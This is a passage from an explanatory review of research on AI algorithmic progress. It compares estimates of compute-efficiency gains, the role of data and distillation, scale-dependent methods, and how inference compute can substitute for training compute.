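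Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2012–2023 estimate, reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). For all training compute, including post-training, Ho's best guess was a tenfold saving per year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho also revised the older study's interval to 1.5- to 64-fold a year after its data were updated. As a check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took the same amount of compute to train and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies a two- to fivefold saving per year. The tenfold figure is a judgement, because little is public about how much compute post-training uses.

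Insiders' figures can also be hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that such figures may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more of the time, and rewrites its software to restore the old rate of use. The company may call the rewrite a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by their usual rate of use has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

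### Falling prices for running models

The cost of using a model has also fallen fast, but that is a different quantity. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recorded the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Lower profit margins and cheaper chips explain part of the fall. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and should therefore sell close to cost, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

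This threefold gain is similar to the estimate for 2012–2023 only by coincidence. It measures savings in the compute needed to run a model, while the older estimate measures savings in the compute needed to train one. The two can move in opposite directions, as when developers train small models on extra data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that most of the fall in running costs comes from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one.

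In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of achieving a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition removes it. The 13-fold figure also reflects these premiums and cheaper hardware, so it is not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

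| Source | Period | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | to 2025 | Training compute for a given benchmark capability | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least pretraining compute that matches an earlier model | 16 to 60 |
| Ho | best guess, 2026 | All training compute for a given capability | 10 (2 to 50) |
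| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model at a given score | 5 to 10; about 3 from algorithms |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Cost of running a model at a given score | 13 |

Forecasting how far a leading laboratory could get on a fixed stock of chips requires the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to copy. Nobody has observed that rate directly, because it depends on how well the old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

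### Differences between laboratories

In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, every laboratory is equally efficient in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that laboratories clearly differ in efficiency, and that these differences may bias the result. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, so the quality of the methods and the scale of the training run are probably related.

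If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have low losses for both reasons. The formula includes only the data, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the best laboratories instead use less data because their methods work well without it, the formula underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias in estimated algorithmic progress always has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and the quality of methods. That correlation could plausibly be positive or negative.

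The bias could be large. The rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the data exponent β, so an estimate of β that is too low makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed. Taken at face value, the gap means that they overstated the rate ninefold. If they overstated the overall rate by the same factor, algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 12% a year and take more than six years to double.

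Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues left out E, the part of the loss that no training can remove. Without E, the loss seems to respond less to data than it really does, which lowers β. It also seems to respond less to the passage of time, in about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two responses changes little. Ho and colleagues report that leaving out E made no practical difference to their estimated halving time. The ninefold figure therefore probably exaggerates the error, but the underlying problem remains.

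Whitfill also ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. With true progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Nearly every estimate based on published models has the same weakness, including those that use benchmarks.

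### How much of the gain is better data

Even an unbiased residual would not show what had improved. Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the improvement. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as 2023's Llama 2 but is far more capable. It was trained on more data and, more importantly, on data much closer to the tasks that people test. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to synthetic mathematics problems, code and questions with worked answers. They also pay experts to write examples. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

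Developers rarely train a new design on an old dataset, so they seldom see the effect of the data separately. Millidge bases this argument on experience, without detailed measurements. The argument also applies better to benchmark scores than to the estimate for 2012–2023, because training on exam questions does little to help a model predict Wikipedia text. Cleaner data could still have lowered the loss, and Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot separate better data from better use of data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page now counts improvements in data quality as well as in algorithms and training techniques.

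Distillation can produce especially large apparent savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute, a saving of more than 30-fold that excludes the compute used to train BERT. Savings from training on synthetic data from a larger model likewise leave out the larger model's compute. Ho notes that distillation does not fit the definition of effective compute, because it lets a developer match an existing model with little compute but does not make the largest training runs any more capable. Someone has to train the large model first, so distillation replaces compute for followers much more than for leaders.

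Ho largely accepts Millidge's argument. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs do not seem different enough to explain that. Ho thinks most of the gain probably came from better data, and some from methods that work better at larger scale. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced that these two sources account for the whole gain. The 2012–2023 study attributed most algorithmic gains to more efficient use of data, but Ho considers this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted the credit to parameters.

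Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a modern replica of GPT-2, matches the original on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

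### Retraining old methods on new data

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. The researchers took one publicly documented training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. At each compute budget, they looked for the best balance of model size and data, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

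At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These are efficiency gains of about 51% and 24% a year. The researchers also report that the two kinds of improvement are largely independent, since adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores.

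Yet switching from the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold. Even 65% a year, the top of the stated error range, compounds to only 20-fold. Some of the difference may be noise or may depend on where on the curves the researchers took their measurements. Still, savings measured one at a time do not necessarily multiply, although calculations of effective compute usually assume that they do.

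The share attributed to data also depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 dataset with a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks are mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and such material helps little with those. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on programming tests.

The experiment's small scale is a more serious limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10^26 operations, more than ten million times the experiment's largest budget. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps leading models. The experiment also left out synthetic data, text written by experts and everything companies keep secret. These omissions may explain why its combined rate is so far below the threefold a year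 usually quoted.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* also cautions against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Much of that work kept large training runs from failing, for example by preventing numerical instability or fitting the model into memory. Such methods may save no compute on a small run, but developers cannot use more chips without them. They complement compute, and a formula that multiplies efficiency by compute does not capture this relationship.

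Gains from data are also limited. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only by a limited amount. Further gains would have to come from new sources or synthetic data, whose value the experiment did not measure.

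## Whether algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training

If a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, a laboratory can keep gaining from better algorithms without buying more chips. The usual definition of effective compute assumes that this share is the same at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models of different sizes with old and new methods.

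The compute-equivalent gain can be treated as a function of compute, f(C). A new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. The improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if it varies.

### Removing improvements one at a time

The researchers ran ablations on a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A better way of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range gave the largest gain, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44 and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less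 than 5% difference.

These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together, the model needed only 1.33 times the compute, rather than the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017. The combined gain was 7.9, whereas multiplying the single gains gives 21.7. They think this is because the parts of a modern design suit one another, so an old part does worse there than it did in its original setting.

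They did not test better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Including published estimates for these raises the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000 for roughly the same period, about 290 times as much.

### Transformers and LSTMs at different sizes

To see whether scale could explain the gap, the researchers trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

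They fitted a curve of this form to each design, where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training removes:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. On these curves, lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 100 times as much with an LSTM. In general, if the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂, the gain grows in proportion to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1), where C is the compute used with the new method.

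A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern Transformer. The improvements made after 2017 and the newer optimiser therefore seem to help about equally at every size tested. At this exponent, the gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, where C is compute, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers estimate that the gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

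### The correction to Kaplan's scaling advice

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws implying that model size should grow as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The Chinchilla study later found that the two should grow about equally.

The MIT researchers calculated how much this correction reduces the compute needed for training. Assuming the Chinchilla formula is true, they worked out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's advice, then the compute the Chinchilla mix needs to match it. The compute needed falls by a factor of almost exactly 1 (essentially no reduction) at 10^19 operations, where the two recipes nearly coincide, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and about 18 at 10^24. These factors come from a formula rather than an experiment,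 and it is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

### The extrapolated total

The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as the compute frontier for 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's advice | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's mix to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
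| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The two scale-dependent changes together multiply efficiency by about 1,300, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain. Much of the 1,300-fold gain came after the Transformer's invention, as developers trained Transformers with more compute.

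A total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 works out at about 2.1-fold a year. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenisation, innovations they did not test or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

The total is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. It has also changed between versions of the paper. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930. A summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolates to a larger budget and attributes 91% of the gains to the two changes, a share that is much more stable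 than the total.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

When gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the measured rate depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but exponentially more compute. The MIT researchers calculate that the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

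*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the problem with a simpler case. If the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs were ten times larger at 2025 compute budgets than at 2018 budgets, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even if nobody had changed an algorithm after 2018. This is hard to detect in historical data because compute budgets rose steadily, so a trend in compute looks much like a trend in methods.

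Benchmark-based estimates have the same difficulty. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better software never changes the slope of the line relating capability to compute, and the paper leaves the possibility of a change in slope to future work.

### When better algorithms need more compute

Under the usual formula, capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the MIT results that this formula is wrong, because past progress favoured large training runs. They offer an extreme alternative:

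capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. The table compares the two formulas, in arbitrary units.

| Algorithms A | Compute T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

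With compute fixed at 10, capability stops rising at 100, which is T². Once A exceeds T, improving algorithms by one percent adds nothing, whereas one percent more compute raises capability by about two percent. Doubling compute then quadruples capability, because it also puts algorithms that were already available to use.

In this model, more compute can make up for weaker algorithms, but better algorithms can make up for a lack of compute only up to a point. A laboratory can reach a capability of 100 with T = 10 and A = 10, or with T = 50 and A = 2, but with T = 5 it can never exceed 25. Compute and algorithms are therefore strong complements for a laboratory that is short of compute, although the usual formula gives an elasticity of substitution of 1 everywhere.

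The experiments support a milder version of this claim, that the historically important methods helped much less at small scale. The Transformer's advantage shrinks in smaller runs but doesn't vanish, and the results don't show a hard ceiling on what better algorithms could achieve with a fixed budget.

Scale dependence also affects how economists estimate the value of better algorithms. If capability depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, A × T, then one percent better algorithms raise capability as much as one percent more compute, so scaling laws measure both effects. Cunningham and colleagues use this shortcut in their calculations, but note that it fails if algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones, in which case scaling laws measure only the effect of compute.

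### Doubts about the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 operations, and the researchers extrapolated their curves to a budget five orders of magnitude larger. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that how strongly the gains depend on scale might itself change over such a range. A narrow confidence interval for each exponent doesn't rule this out, because it describes only how well the curve fits the small runs.

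The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. The MIT researchers accept that more careful tuning could narrow the gap or change its slope, though they found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than the single-layer version they used.

Another objection is that the study covers only part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. It measures pretraining loss on one dataset, takes the effect of better data from published estimates, and stops in 2023. It therefore leaves out most of post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

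These omissions could bias the result in either direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the study may understate scale dependence, because it treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other papers, in which the estimated gain from mixture-of-experts is 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and rises with compute in both. Data filtering may work the other way, since according to another paper Forethought cites, it helps small runs but does harm once there is enough compute. Reinforcement learning probably needs a fairly capable model to start from, because the model must sometimes succeed to be rewarded, but nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

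Recent progress fits the theory less well. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Progress should have slowed if it had come mainly from using known methods at ever larger scale. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation, but both could be true, because better data could also change how quickly performance improves with compute.

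### Whether researchers would find other methods

Even if the historical pattern is real, it may not hold with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to perfect small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of what they had, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever is most profitable under current conditions.

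Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them already, but does not rule out that large numbers of highly capable AI researchers could find them. This objection is weaker if few people have had a reason to look. Competitions that fix the model size provide some evidence, because their contestants have a reason to look.

One such competition is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024. Contestants race to train a model with about 124 million parameters, similar to the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text, using eight chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate how many operations each record run used. Almost all the speedup came from using fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from running the chips more efficiently.

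Gundlach treats the starting point as typical of 2019 and finds that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year up to 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Contestants made these gains in about two years, but they could use methods that others had developed since 2019. The annual rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date.

The speedrun result is close to the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach derives from the MIT study for runs of 10^18 operations. Gundlach spreads a 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, while Forethought spreads the same gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets nearly 1.9-fold a year, a doubling time of about 13 months. The agreement with the speedrun is also partly a coincidence, because the 155-fold gain includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the speedrun does not. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the MIT results imply a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach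 suspects that the MIT study missed some innovations and that some speedrun tricks work only in the competition.

| Source | Setting | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, from the MIT study | 10^18 operations, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 1.58-fold |
| Gundlach | Speedrun with fixed model size and data | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 10^19 operations, better recipes only | 2019–2025 | 1.24-fold |
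| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 10^19 operations, better recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | A guess for core methods, apart from the Transformer itself | 2018–2026 | at most about 1.3-fold |

All these rates are lower than the nearly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, but none is close to zero. They are based on different baselines and performance measures, so the similarity between some of them is weak evidence for any particular number.

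The speedrun gives some support to the idea of directed technical change. Its gains were slightly larger in small models than in larger ones, and its founder, Keller Jordan, has noted that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Contestants thus seem to have found methods suited to the model size used in the competition. But the competition attracts far less effort than a leading laboratory would devote to the problem, so its results are weak evidence of the fastest possible rate of algorithmic progress.

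### Finding large-scale methods with small experiments

A fixed compute budget could also make scale-dependent methods harder to discover. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally at different scales, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt performance until compute increases. They put the Transformer in the second group and estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold, based on the results in the original 2017 paper.

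They also trained GPT-2-style models at two small sizes. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5. Methods classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as size increased.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* offers thin experimental evidence of compute dependence. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion pointed out that only one of the methods tested, multi-query attention, was classed as compute-dependent. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, and the experiment did not measure that cost. The classification of the most important methods therefore rests on the researchers' reading of earlier papers.

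*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author's account of the study, concludes that hardware and algorithms are complements, because developing and validating the most valuable methods takes large amounts of compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments were close to the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent method.

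Forethought adds that a method whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to notice as experiments get larger. With the compute available in 2026, for example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. If the compute budget is fixed, methods no longer become easier to notice in this way, which is a reason to expect slower progress than in the past. But Forethought also gives a reason to be less confident in that forecast. If each level of compute makes different methods worthwhile, past progress at 10^18 operations is a poor guide to how many useful methods remain at 10^27.

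## Post-training and inference compute as replacements for pretraining

A developer that cannot afford a larger pretraining run can still improve an existing model by training it further or by using more compute to answer each question. Further training is a one-off cost, while extra inference compute adds to the cost of every answer.

Most of the gains come from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL), tool use and longer reasoning. For reasoning models, developers use RL mainly on tasks where a program can check which attempts to reward, such as mathematics questions or code with tests. Tool use gives the model a calculator, a search engine or a place to run code, usually after some fine-tuning on when to use them. Longer reasoning can include revising earlier work, or producing many candidate answers and picking one. RL makes longer reasoning more effective because it teaches a model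 to use long chains of steps well.

### Early estimates of the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed the benefits of post-training methods as compute-equivalent gains. They relied on published results rather than new experiments, looking for cases where a small model that used a method beat a larger model that did not. The ratio of the two models' training compute gave a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20-fold.

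Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
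| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| An agent that searches over possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier science tests | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning and RL on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

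The gains are much narrower than those from pretraining, which tends to improve everything at once. Toolformer had access to a translation system but translated no better. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT comes from human ratings, which its training optimised. A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining does little for a particular test. Davidson and colleagues fitted a trend line to the mathematics results and estimated that one combination of methods was equivalent to 1.2 million times the training compute. They called some of these estimates implausibly high.

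The figures in the table cover only compute. One method, which trained a model to check each step of a solution, used compute equal to about 0.001% of that used in pretraining, but it also needed 800,000 human judgements. At five seconds each, those would take more than a thousand hours. In this case, labour and data replaced pretraining compute at least as much as post-training compute did.

Training the first models to reason at length produced about as large a gain as these earlier methods. Epoch AI lists an estimated gain of roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on tests such as GPQA and MATH.

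### Buying back training compute with inference compute

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines how much inference compute a developer needs to make up for a smaller training run. The researchers fitted curves to published data on several techniques and drew isoquants for those techniques.

One dataset covered programs that play the board game Hex and search through possible moves before choosing one. For weak programs, about 40 times more search made up for cutting training by a factor of 10. The range of possible trades shrank as play approached perfection and vanished at perfect play, because the program needed both a well-trained network and a lot of search.

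Another dataset came from AlphaCode, a system that generates many candidate programs for a coding problem. When it could submit only ten candidates, generating more eventually stopped helping. At most, 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. When it could test every candidate, generating more kept helping over the whole range studied. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated from a fitted curve that six orders of magnitude of inference could then replace four of training, but they had low confidence in this result because they had extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On a set of mathematics problems, the returns from extra samples fell to zero even with unlimited attempts.

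Repeated attempts cannot make up for a very weak model, for a simple reason. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but at a success rate of 0.001% that chance falls to 0.1%. The user still has to recognise the correct answer.

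*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark to test whether extra inference compute can replace pretraining. It compared a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered in a single attempt. The small model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched through possible solution steps while a second model scored them.

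The researchers gave both sides the same total compute, counting pretraining and all later use. The small model's allowance therefore depends on R, the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in pretraining. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the small one can use this multiple of its normal inference compute:

M + 3(M − 1)/R

With M = 14, the multiple is about 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79 and 16 when R is 22. A developer that expects little use can use the money saved on training to buy a lot of computation per question, while a developer that expects heavy use has to spread the same saving over far more answers.

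Extra inference usually worked better than a larger model on easy and intermediate questions and when use was light, while the larger model usually worked better on hard questions or when use was heavy. On the hardest questions, extra inference brought very little benefit at any budget. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the small model already solved them, so difficulty is relative to that model. They concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

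The comparison is biased in both directions. It favours the small model because the larger one got no extra inference compute, and because the researchers didn't count the compute used to judge each question's difficulty. But the search and revision methods were simple, and newer models reason much better.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the task is easy enough and the method of choosing among answers is good. This advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

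Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a joint law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. One version adds a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of pass@k. Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. Under this law, the best plan is to train a much smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Roberts and colleagues trained such models and found that they did better, both before and after fine-tuning. They used eight easy tests suited to small models. Like the original Chinchilla formula, the law makes its inputs complements by construction.

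### An isoquant from published figures

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, collected results for recent models, including reasoning models. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. These counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the gap as 1.4 orders.

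The gap in compute is probably smaller than the gap in tokens, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and so use less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so the compute gap would be a factor of 4.5. The comparison also uses the best ten models in each group, which differ in developer and release date as well as training compute.

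Combined with the rules of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson, this gives a rough isoquant:

| Change in training compute | Change in inference compute that keeps performance level | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 times more | 10 times less | Most tasks |
| 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more | Most language tasks that do not depend on specific facts or skills |
| 100 times less | 100 to 1,000 times more | Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable steps |
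| 1,000 to 10,000 times less | 100,000 to 1 million times more | Only tasks with cheap checking and many attempts |

For an ordinary task, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute, and this substitution works over a range of one or two orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate, with ten times the inference compute worth 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pretraining. Beyond that range, the isoquant becomes nearly vertical, and no realistic amount of inference compensates for further cuts in training. Ruiloba Portilla likewise found that, in every release period examined, scores levelled off as token use grew.

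These exchange rates, the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute, are ratios of the two inputs' output elasticities, not values of σ. σ depends on how the rate changes along the isoquant. If the rate stays constant, σ is 1, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. If each further tenfold cut in training compute requires more orders of magnitude of inference compute than the last, σ is below 1.

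None of these studies reports a σ for training and inference compute, but the rules of thumb allow a rough estimate. Suppose a tenfold cut in either input requires a hundredfold increase in the other, which is the unfavourable end of the range for ordinary tasks. A CES function that fits both trades has equal weights and a σ of 0.83. Under this function, no amount of inference compute could make up for a cut in training compute of more than about 28-fold, which agrees with the observed limit of one or two orders of magnitude. At the favourable end, where a tenfold increase in either input offsets a tenfold cut in the other, σ is 1 and there is no limit.

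This is only an illustration, because the rules of thumb mix several techniques and tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson thought a CES function could describe tradeoffs whose range stays the same as models grow, such as the one between model size and training data. They proposed other formulas for tasks that models can almost master and for tasks with unlimited attempts.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

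Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of how RL improves with compute, using more than 400,000 hours of time on graphics processors (GPU-hours). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the share of held-out problems it solved. The researchers described each run with an S-shaped curve:

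R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is RL compute, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Some ceiling is inevitable because scores can't exceed 100%, but the best recipe levelled off at 61%. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

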